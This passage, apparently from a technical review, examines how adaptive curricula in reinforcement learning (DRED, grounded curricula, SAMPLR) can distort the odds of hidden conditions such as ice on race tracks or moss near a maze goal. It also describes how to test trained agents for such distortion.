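P_real assigns probabilities to the real levels based on their scores, P_all does the same for all levels, and P_age gives higher probability to real levels that the agent has not played recently. The weight η rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and ρ is 0.3. All training levels are therefore real at first, at least 65 per cent are real halfway through, and at least 30 per cent are real at the end. Garcin and colleagues introduced the gradual change because they found unrealistic levels especially harmful early in training.

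### The moss-and-lava experiment

Garcin and colleagues tested DRED in grid mazes where the agent sees only a few tiles around it and has to find a hidden goal. Moss is more common near the goal and lava far from it. Stepping on lava ends the episode without a reward. A good agent therefore explores mossy areas first and avoids areas with a lot of lava.

A generator that places tiles at random removes this connection. Moss in its levels gives no information about the goal, so an agent trained on them has no reason to follow it. This is the same problem as with the painted box in Sokoban.

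There were three sets of test levels. The first contained 2,048 new levels from the same source as the 512 real ones. The second contained 448 edge cases with unfamiliar wall patterns and two to five times less moss, half of which also had two to five times more lava. The third contained 216 levels with nine times the area of the training levels. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved over five training runs.

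| Method | Training levels | New levels | Edge cases | Large levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED with VAE | Real, then also generated | 95 | 87 | 46 |
| EL-DRED | Real, then also edited | 89 | 80 | 34 |
| Ordinary PLR | Real, chosen by value loss | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| Uniform sampling | Real, chosen at random | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| ACCEL-D | Real and edited from the start | 57 | 41 | 13 |
| DR | Random | 49 | 46 | 16 |
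| ACCEL | Random, then edited | 36 | 31 | 6 |
| PLR⊥ | Random, chosen by estimated regret | 29 | 19 | 2 |

ACCEL extends PLR⊥ by making small random changes to high-scoring levels. Agents trained with PLR⊥ and ACCEL did well on the levels these methods selected but badly on the real ones, so the agents had learned a different task.

DR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL had no access to the 512 real levels, so their low scores show mainly that the data is valuable. Uniform sampling is a fairer comparison for DRED because both had those levels. Uniform sampling solved 99 per cent of its training levels but only 77 per cent of new ones, which suggests memorisation. DRED closed most of that gap.

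The two variants of DRED separate the effects of its parts. EL-DRED, which replaces the VAE with ACCEL's random edits, performed almost as well as the full method. The differences in average score were not statistically significant, although a separate comparison of individual runs favoured the VAE. ACCEL-D differs from EL-DRED only in keeping η at 1, so edited levels compete for replay from the start. This lowered the success rate on new levels from 89 to 57 per cent. For this task, introducing artificial levels gradually apparently mattered more than the choice of generator.

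### Mixing real tasks into the curriculum

A simpler safeguard is to replace some of the teacher's levels with real ones throughout training. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this to robot navigation, and their 2025 method GACL (Grounded Adaptive Curriculum Learning) extends it to a four-legged robot. At each curriculum step, the algorithm picks a real task with probability ε, the grounding probability. Otherwise the teacher generates the task.

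The teacher is a reinforcement learning agent. It chooses a code, and the decoder of a VAE trained on real tasks turns the code into an obstacle map or a piece of terrain. The teacher's reward is the student's regret, which the algorithm estimates with a second agent, as in Dennis and colleagues' method. The teacher also observes the previous task and how well the student did on it, so that it can adapt the difficulty.

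Wang and colleagues tested navigation on BARN, a benchmark in which a wheeled robot must cross a cluttered space without touching anything. They compared their method with ordinary training on real tasks, a curriculum that experts arranged by difficulty, and CLUTR. CLUTR is an earlier method whose teacher also works with learned codes but uses neither the student's history nor real tasks.

| Success rate | Navigation | Four-legged robot |
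|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Expert curriculum | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Grounded curriculum | 81.9% | 79.2% |
| Grounded curriculum, ε = 0 | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The reported 6.8 per cent improvement over CLUTR in navigation is relative, and the absolute difference is 5.2 percentage points. The navigation results are only moderate evidence because they come from three runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 5 points. The same navigation results appear in both papers, so the independent confirmation comes from the results on the four-legged robot.

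Setting ε to 0, which removed real tasks from the mix, hurt performance more than any other change Wang and colleagues tested. The method then did about as well in navigation as training with no curriculum, even though its VAE had learned from real tasks, so imitating real tasks was not enough by itself in this experiment.

There was no large collection of actual places, so the "real" tasks came from computer programs that the teacher knew only through samples. Wang and colleagues also ran a trained policy on a physical robot in 2024. It could cross a real obstacle course but sometimes failed, which they attribute partly to differences between simulated and real physics. Knowing the right distribution of tasks would not fix those differences.

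### Realistic levels with the wrong odds

DRED and the grounded curricula keep training close to reality, but they select complete levels based on the agent's performance, so they can still change how often a hidden parameter value occurs.

In the fruit task, an agent that always eats the banana has a higher absolute value loss on banana levels, so DRED would replay those levels more often than they occur, even if every level in its store were real. Garcin and colleagues measured such a shift in their mazes. They compared how often each type of tile occurred at each distance from the goal, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Ordinary PLR had a divergence of 0.29 from uniform sampling of the 512 real levels, even though it trained only on those levels, while DRED had a divergence of 0.11.

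PLR's temperature of 0.1 may explain part of this difference, because it concentrates replay on the few highest-scoring levels. As generated levels enter, DRED moves towards a temperature of 1, which spreads replay more widely.

With random levels, the divergence was 0.42 for DR and 0.46 for PLR⊥. ACCEL-D and ordinary PLR both had a divergence of 0.29, but ACCEL-D solved far fewer new levels, so the size of the shift did not determine how much it reduced performance. Garcin and colleagues also propose the ShiftGap, which measures that reduction.

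DRED's agents could succeed in the mazes without learning the right odds, because heading for moss is a good plan whether moss makes the goal slightly or much more likely to be near. The maze experiment tests whether training preserves the direction of the cue. In the fruit task, however, even a moderate shift in the odds can cross the threshold at which the best choice changes.

The generator can also change how often a condition appears. In the black-ice simulator, one real track in 28 has an ice rate above 0.2. If a level halfway between two real tracks had the average of their ice rates, only about one such level in 130 would exceed 0.2. A VAE may not average the rates exactly, but a designer should compare the extremes of the generated levels with those of the sample. DRED also discards generated levels that the agent has not solved, which can make a condition rarer if it often causes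 failure.

Including real tasks in training limits the error in the odds but removes it only when all the tasks are real (ε = 1). If the teacher in the fruit task offered only apple levels, more than 77 per cent of training would have to use real levels to keep the overall share of apples below the threshold, which would leave little room for a curriculum.

A designer could instead combine a learned generator with naive grounding. The teacher would choose only the visible part v, and the generator would draw the hidden part from an estimate of P̄(θ′ | v). In the moss mazes, for example, the teacher could choose the walls, and the generator would place the goal, moss and lava together, because moving the goal without the moss would break the cue. The same estimate could supply the prior for SAMPLR's belief model. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning an estimate from samples, even during training,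 but their experiments used the exact distribution. Neither Garcin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested this combination.

### Biased samples

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias from a collection method that favours some cases. Suppose a mountain road has ice on 12 per cent of days, and people make half as many trips on icy days as on dry ones. Ice then occurs on only 6.4 per cent of the trips in a driving log. A log of a million trips would estimate that 6.4 per cent very precisely, but it would still underestimate how often the road is icy.

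With the earlier returns, the threshold for slowing down is 8.7 per cent, which lies between these two rates. A driver trained on the log would take the first bend fast and earn 4.0 on average over all days, while driving slowly would earn 5.5. Whether this counts as an error depends on how people will use the car. The correct rate is 6.4 per cent if the owners also stay at home on icy days, but 12 per cent if the car is a delivery van that goes out every day. Before collecting data, a designer has to decide which trips the true distribution should describe.

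If the designer knows how the collection method favours some cases, they can correct the estimate with weights. In this example, counting each icy trip twice restores the 12 per cent. A short random sample, such as readings from a roadside sensor on randomly chosen days, can show how inaccurate the large log is. Some ice may also go unrecorded. For example, a car that registers ice only when it slips will undercount ice on roads where people drive carefully.

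Jiang and colleagues warn that if a designer uses SAMPLR with a biased estimate of user demographics, the resulting policy may still favour some groups. SAMPLR removes the bias that the curriculum adds, but it treats the estimate as correct. A group missing from the data would have zero probability in the target distribution, however often the teacher included it in training.

A generator can reproduce the same bias. If all 512 sample levels came from one city, DRED would have little basis for generating another city's streets. The published experiments don't test this, because their real levels and main test levels came from the same source. DRED's good results on the edge cases suggest it can tolerate some mismatch, but the moss kept the same meaning in those cases.

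### When there is no sample

For a new product or a place nobody has measured, the designer can start with a range of plausible rates. If experts agree that the apple is correct on somewhere between 30 and 60 per cent of levels, the banana is the better choice across that whole range, so a more exact figure would not change the policy.

If the range of plausible rates includes a threshold, a sensor that reveals the hidden value may be more useful than any estimate. Otherwise, the designer can limit the worst-case regret over that range, or train the agent at many rates and have it estimate the actual one from its early experience after deployment.

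A trial period can also supply the missing data. Simchowitz and colleagues analyse a procedure in which the learner explores for several episodes, estimates the prior from the results and then acts on it. The driver's trial could be a series of slow trips during which the car measures ice. If the true rate is one tile in sixteen, the car would need to test one tile on each of about 390 different roads to put its estimate two standard errors below the 8.7 per cent threshold. It would also need a way to detect ice at low speed, such as a friction sensor or brief braking tests at random points. If it relied on accidental slips, it would underestimate how common ice is, because a car slips less often when driven slowly.

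## Testing whether a trained agent has learned the curriculum's odds

An agent can learn the curriculum's odds even if the designer has chosen a sound correction and estimated the true distribution well. A programming slip that stores the ice along with the track is enough, and the training returns may look normal. The designer therefore has to test the trained agent too:

1. Log how often each hidden value occurs in training, and compare this with the true distribution P̄.
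2. Score the agent on new levels whose hidden values come from P̄.
3. Fix the hidden parameter at a series of values, including some beyond its usual range, and score the agent at each one.
4. Put comparison agents, trained with DR and with naive grounding, through the same tests.
5. Present the agent with fixed histories and check the decision it makes after each.

The black-ice driving experiment by Jiang and colleagues covers the first four steps.

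### The black-ice experiment

The experiment uses a racing simulator that generates each training track as a closed curve from 12 random control points. Each tile of a track is icy with probability q, which is drawn for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution. Icy tiles have zero friction, so the car can neither accelerate nor brake on them. The ice does not appear in the images the agent receives. On a track with L tiles, the agent earns 1000/L for each tile it visits and loses 0.1 per time step, so its return is negative if the time penalty exceeds the reward for tiles.

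Jiang and colleagues compared DR, PLR⊥, PLR⊥ with naive grounding, and SAMPLR, which trains on outcomes simulated with the true odds. They trained ten agents with each method for 5 million steps, then tested them without further training on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. In one test the ice rates came from Beta(1, 15), and in the others q was fixed at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

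### Logging the ice

PLR⊥ gave its drivers too little ice in training. Their cars drove over a smaller share of icy tiles than cars trained with DR or naive grounding.

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that regret grows with the size of the possible return. Suppose, for example, that a driver gets two thirds of the possible return on every track. On a dry track where the best driver earns 900, its regret is 300. On a very icy track where the best driver earns 90, its regret is 30. A teacher that ranks tracks by regret will choose the dry one, although the driver is equally far from mastering both.

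SAMPLR uses the same kind of score but computes it from simulated outcomes, and its cars met more ice than those of any other method. Two versions of one teacher skewed the frequency of ice in opposite directions. A designer can't predict from a method's name or a condition's difficulty whether the curriculum will make that condition more or less common.

The log should record the share of ice on whole tracks as well as on the tiles the car visits. Suppose nine tracks in ten are dry and the car drives 200 tiles on each, while the tenth has ice on half its tiles and the car slides off after 20. The teacher has put ice on 5 per cent of all tiles, but only about 0.5 per cent of the tiles the car visits are icy. Jiang and colleagues report ice as a share of visited tiles, so part of PLR⊥'s shortfall could come from cars leaving icy tracks early rather than from the teacher's choices.

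Which number should match P̄ depends on the correction:

- **DR and naive grounding:** the plain share of each hidden value, checked separately for each kind of visible level.
- **Importance weighting:** the share after weighting.
- **SAMPLR:** the share in the simulated outcomes after a given history. After 12 icy tiles in 20, for example, about 36 per cent of the simulated tiles ahead should have ice. The teacher's own tracks may have far more, and that is not a fault.

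### Scores at the true ice rates

The table gives the average return over ten runs and its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

| Ice rate in the test | DR | PLR⊥ | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, Beta(1, 15) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 0.2 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
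| 0.4 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 0.6 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 0.8 | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

The comparison between PLR⊥ and naive grounding in the first row best isolates the harm from CICS. Both methods use the same teacher, score and number of policy updates, and differ only in whether the teacher controls the ice. Losing the true odds lowered the return by 75 points, or 12 per cent. A Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gives p ≈ 0.006 from the published averages and errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

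PLR⊥ also scored below DR, but the 38-point gap is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.24). It is harder to interpret, too, because DR updates its policy after every episode and PLR⊥ after only half of them. A designer who compared PLR⊥ only with DR could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Naive grounding and SAMPLR did equally well at the true rates, so SAMPLR's driver had not become too cautious, even though it had encountered much more ice in training.

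Returns vary a lot between runs, especially for an uncorrected curriculum. Given the spread in this experiment, a designer would need about 20 runs of PLR⊥ and 20 of naive grounding for a 5 per cent loss to be two standard errors above zero. The 40 final runs in the driving experiment took roughly 1,140 hours of computing, out of a total of about 11,500 hours including the search for good settings.

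### Sweeping the ice rate

An average score under P̄ barely reflects performance in rare conditions, because only about one track in 210 has an ice rate above 0.3. If an agent gained 120 points on every such track, its average would rise by only 0.6. The sweep makes such differences visible. At q = 0.4, SAMPLR scored 120 points more than naive grounding, equivalent to covering another 12 per cent of the track if both cars take the same time.

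Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's lead is significant at p < 0.001 for ice rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and at p < 0.05 for 0.8. These values are smaller than the table suggests. Welch tests on the ten runs give the following:

| Ice rate | SAMPLR against DR | SAMPLR against naive grounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | p ≈ 0.04 | p ≈ 0.01 |
| 0.6 | p ≈ 0.02 | p ≈ 0.02 |
| 0.8 | p ≈ 0.14 | p ≈ 0.03 |

The published p-values may count individual tracks or episodes as separate observations. Episodes driven by the same agent share that agent's faults, so the training run is the safer unit of analysis. The advantage at 0.4 and 0.6 is probably still real, but less certain than p < 0.001 implies.

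The pattern of scores across ice rates is better evidence of an agent's odds than a single low score, because an agent with the correct odds can still score badly. Naive grounding trains with the correct odds but earned −139 at q = 0.8, because its agents had rarely practised on such tracks and no agent can drive well without brakes. An agent that expects too little ice should do relatively well on dry tracks and fall behind as the ice increases. One that expects too much should do worse on dry tracks and catch up as the ice increases. If an agent is worse than the grounded one by a similar amount at every ice rate, it probably just drives badly.

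PLR⊥ had the lowest average at every rate in the table, which fits either explanation. It trailed naive grounding by 75 points at the true rates and by 32 to 40 points at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where the errors are too large to establish a trend. The published table leaves out the ice-free tracks, which would be the most useful comparison because a driver that was merely too bold should do well on them.

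To find the levels an agent handles worst, a tester should rank them on one set of episodes and score them on another. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a benchmark on simulated four-legged robots, illustrates this with an agent that succeeds half the time on each of 2,000 levels and gets four attempts at each. If the same episodes are used for ranking and scoring, bad luck alone makes the worst quarter of the levels appear to have a success rate of 0.19. Scoring on separate episodes gives an estimate of 0.49.

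### What the driving experiment leaves open

This result comes from one driving domain, where SAMPLR had the exact posterior for the ice and a perfect copy of the simulator. It may do less well with an estimated posterior and simulator.

As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the driving network has no memory, so the experiment tests whether the driver has learned a suitable general level of caution but hardly tests whether it updates its beliefs correctly.

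The choice of settings is a smaller concern. Jiang and colleagues tuned their methods on the Italian, Singaporean and German circuits, which are part of the benchmark they later used for testing. They tuned with an ice rate of 0.2, more than three times the true average. The main settings were the same for all methods, so the tuning probably did not decide the ranking, but it may have favoured cautious driving. Tuning on separate tracks with ice drawn from P̄ is better.

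### ShiftGap

Training a set of comparison agents is expensive, so a measure that needs only the agent under test would be convenient. Garcin and colleagues, who developed the level generator DRED, propose one called the shift-induced gap, or ShiftGap:

ShiftGap(π) = Σ_{i∈Λ} P_Λ(i) · Vᵢ(π) − (1/|L|) · Σ_{i∈L} Vᵢ(π)

Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π on level i. Λ is the store of levels, and P_Λ(i) is the probability that the curriculum replays level i. L is the original set of training levels, assumed to be a fair sample of the real ones. The first term of ShiftGap is the agent's average return on the curriculum's mix of levels, and the second is its average return with all original levels weighted equally. ShiftGap is zero if the curriculum samples the original levels uniformly, and computing it requires no separate test levels.

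Garcin and colleagues introduced it because of a result in Miner, one of the 16 Procgen video games. They compared uniform sampling with replay of levels that had a high value loss, over five runs each. With 200 training levels, the two methods scored similarly on new levels, 9.3 for uniform sampling and 9.6 for replay, with standard deviations of 0.3. When they increased the number of training levels, scores on new levels rose under uniform sampling but stopped improving under value-loss replay.

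The gap between scores on training levels and on new ones, the usual measure of generalisation, shrank under both methods and so did not reveal the problem. Under value-loss replay, the gap shrank because the agent got worse on the training levels as a whole. On the curriculum's own mix of levels, it still scored about as well as the uniformly trained agent. ShiftGap matched the drop on the training levels to within measurement error, so the shifted mix accounts for the drop.

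For hidden parameters, ShiftGap can be misleading in both directions. Suppose the original set in the fruit task has seven apple levels and three banana levels, matching the true apple rate of 0.7. The table compares two agents, each playing the best policy for its own curriculum.

| Apple share in the curriculum | Agent eats | Return on the curriculum's mix | Return at the true rate | ShiftGap | Loss against the best policy |
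|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Banana | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Apple | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The first agent has a large ShiftGap only because its curriculum was richer than the real task. Its policy has no fault, since eating the banana is right in both. The second agent has a ShiftGap close to zero but gets 30 per cent less return than it could have. ShiftGap compares one policy across two sets of levels, whereas CICS is about whether a different policy would do better on the real levels.

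Garcin and colleagues also require scores normalised across levels. This creates another problem here, because normalising removes the difference in stakes that makes the banana the right choice. If a correct choice counted as 1 on every level, eating the apple would score 0.7 and eating the banana 0.3, so the worse policy would look better.

ShiftGap is still useful as a low-compute warning that the curriculum's mix differs from the real one in a way that affects returns. To measure the harm, a designer has to compare the agent with a grounded agent on levels from P̄, as in the driving experiment.

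### Low scores from unstable training

An agent can also score badly under P̄ because its neural network has stopped learning well. Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this in Kinetix, a collection of generated two-dimensional physics tasks, using five runs per method and 2 billion training steps. The tasks come in three sizes. Small tasks have at most 7 shapes and 1 joint, and large tasks have up to 16 shapes and 6 joints.

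Under ordinary PLR, the network's parameters kept growing, most of all on the large tasks. On those tasks, the agent also became worse at predicting which situations would lead to higher returns, and its internal representations of different situations became more similar. The teacher nevertheless kept giving high priority to levels the agent rarely solved.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed how the agent learns but kept the curriculum rule, network architecture and amount of simulation the same. They clipped the value network's parameters to a fixed range after every update. They also had the network predict probabilities over 51 ranges of return instead of a single number, which makes it less sensitive to large errors. Together, the changes raised success rates and returns on all three sizes of task. When the small-task runs continued to 5 billion steps, the unmodified agent's return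 declined while the modified agent's kept rising.

The changes also helped agents trained with DR, whose distribution of levels never shifts. Some of the weakness that people blame on a curriculum may therefore come from the learning algorithm.

The study does not test hidden-parameter bias, because it has no hidden condition with a known true rate and no grounded comparison. One of its measures would also miss such a bias, because it only checks whether the agent's predicted returns are in the right order. An agent that predicts a return of 7 before every fruit choice, when the true average is 3, can still rank easy and hard levels correctly.

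Stabilising the agent also changed the teacher's choices, even though the rule for choosing stayed the same, because the scores depend on the agent's predictions. A designer who makes such a change should log the hidden values again.

### Low scores from training that is too hard

The benchmark *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* suggests another explanation for low scores. It compares 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with five runs for each combination of curriculum and robot (350 in total). Eight parameters, such as slope and step height, describe the terrain. Training lasted 300 million steps for one robot and 1 billion for the others.

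This benchmark differs from others in having two simple controls, neither of which adapts to the robot. One is DR on easy terrain only, with every feature reduced to a tenth of its random value, and the other is DR on terrain of mixed difficulty. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the robots, on terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and at full difficulty. Terrain-CL, a method from robotics practice, moves a robot to harder terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it struggles.

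| Curriculum | Go1, quarter | Go1, full | Barkour, quarter | Barkour, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, full range | 34.9 | 3.9 | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| DR, easy | 61.6 | 13.2 | 59.5 | 2.4 |
| DR, mixed | 61.2 | 15.8 | 36.4 | 2.3 |
| PLR⊥ | 45.9 | 8.3 | 33.5 | 2.6 |
| ACCEL | 53.7 | 16.0 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3 | 19.1 | 60.1 | 5.0 |

At quarter difficulty, easy DR, which does not select levels, did much better than both PLR⊥ and full-range DR on both robots. PLR⊥ also beat full-range DR on both robots (p = 0.002 and 0.003), which would normally count as evidence for selecting levels by regret. But easy DR's results suggest that much of the benefit of a curriculum on these robots comes from avoiding terrain that is too hard. The pattern does not hold on Spot, where the largest difference between any two methods at quarter difficulty was 3.8 percentage points.

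The full-difficulty results matter most for a test of CICS. Full-range DR trained on this same distribution, so it had the right odds, but on Go1 it did worse than a policy trained only on easy terrain. An agent can therefore have the right odds and still score badly under the true distribution. A curriculum can also skew the odds but raise the score by teaching the agent to walk.

The robots' policies receive no picture of the terrain, so the terrain is at least partly a hidden parameter. Every curriculum except full-range DR can change how often each kind of terrain occurs relative to the full-difficulty test. But the benchmark does not test for hidden-parameter bias. It has no curriculum variant that restores the true frequencies and leaves everything else unchanged, and it does not examine the policies' implicit predictions after a given history.

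The benchmark suggests adding one more comparison agent to a test of CICS. This agent is trained with DR on easy visible features, with hidden values drawn from P̄. In the driving task, it would train on gentle bends with the true amount of ice. If it outperforms the ordinary DR agent, the ordinary agent lacked skill, and its score is a poor baseline.

### Probing single decisions

An agent's return depends on its skill and luck as well as its beliefs, but a single decision after a fixed history depends mostly on its beliefs, provided the agent can carry out either action. In the fruit task, the tester can place the agent in the last room and record which fruit it chooses, so its trouble with locked doors doesn't affect the result.

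Testing a driver with memory requires choosing the histories more carefully. With the returns from the earlier example, driving fast is better whenever the chance of ice on the next tile is below 8.7 per cent. We can compare a driver that has learned the true prior, Beta(1, 15), with one whose curriculum had far too much ice (a uniform prior) and one whose curriculum had too little (for example, Beta(1, 40)).

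| History | True prior | Too much ice | Too little ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiles yet | 6%, fast | 50%, slow | 2%, fast |
| One icy tile | 12%, slow | 67%, slow | 5%, fast |
| One icy tile, then seven dry | 8%, fast | 20%, slow | 4%, fast |
| Ten dry tiles | 4%, fast | 8%, fast | 2%, fast |

The first two histories are enough to tell the three drivers apart. The last one is a control, because all three should drive fast after ten dry tiles. If a driver is slow there too, none of these priors explains its behaviour, and the tester should look for a lack of skill or a fault in training.

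To run the probe:

1. Calculate the best action after various histories at the true rates and at the rates in the log. Choose histories where the two differ, and a few controls where they agree.
2. Record real episodes that contain these histories, so that the agent does not face inputs it could never receive.
3. Feed the same recording to the agent and to a grounded comparison agent, and read the action probabilities from each network.
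4. Repeat this with several recordings per history and with every training run.

The recordings should include the same evidence in different orders. Chen and colleagues found that order affected trained transformers' choices even where it should not matter, so the effect of one unusual ordering could be mistaken for a wrong prior.

The agent's predicted return is a second source of evidence. An agent that always eats the banana should predict 10(1 − q) just before it eats. A prediction of 7 means it has learned q = 0.3, and a prediction of 3 means it has learned the true rate of 0.7. This test can expose a skewed prior before the prior changes any decision. The test does not work if the value network receives the hidden parameter during training, as in the quadruped benchmark, where it gets a scan of the terrain.

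| Check | Wrong odds | Weak skills or unstable training |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the curriculum's own levels | As good as expected | Low |
| Control histories | Correct action | Often the wrong action |
| Histories where the odds matter | Errors match the skew in the log | Errors have no consistent direction |
| Same curriculum, stabilised training | Errors remain | Errors become rarer |

If an agent has both kinds of fault, the checks will give mixed results. The designer can test whether the curriculum caused the error by retraining with naive grounding and changing nothing else. If the new agents choose correctly after the histories where the old ones failed, the curriculum's control of the hidden parameter caused the error.
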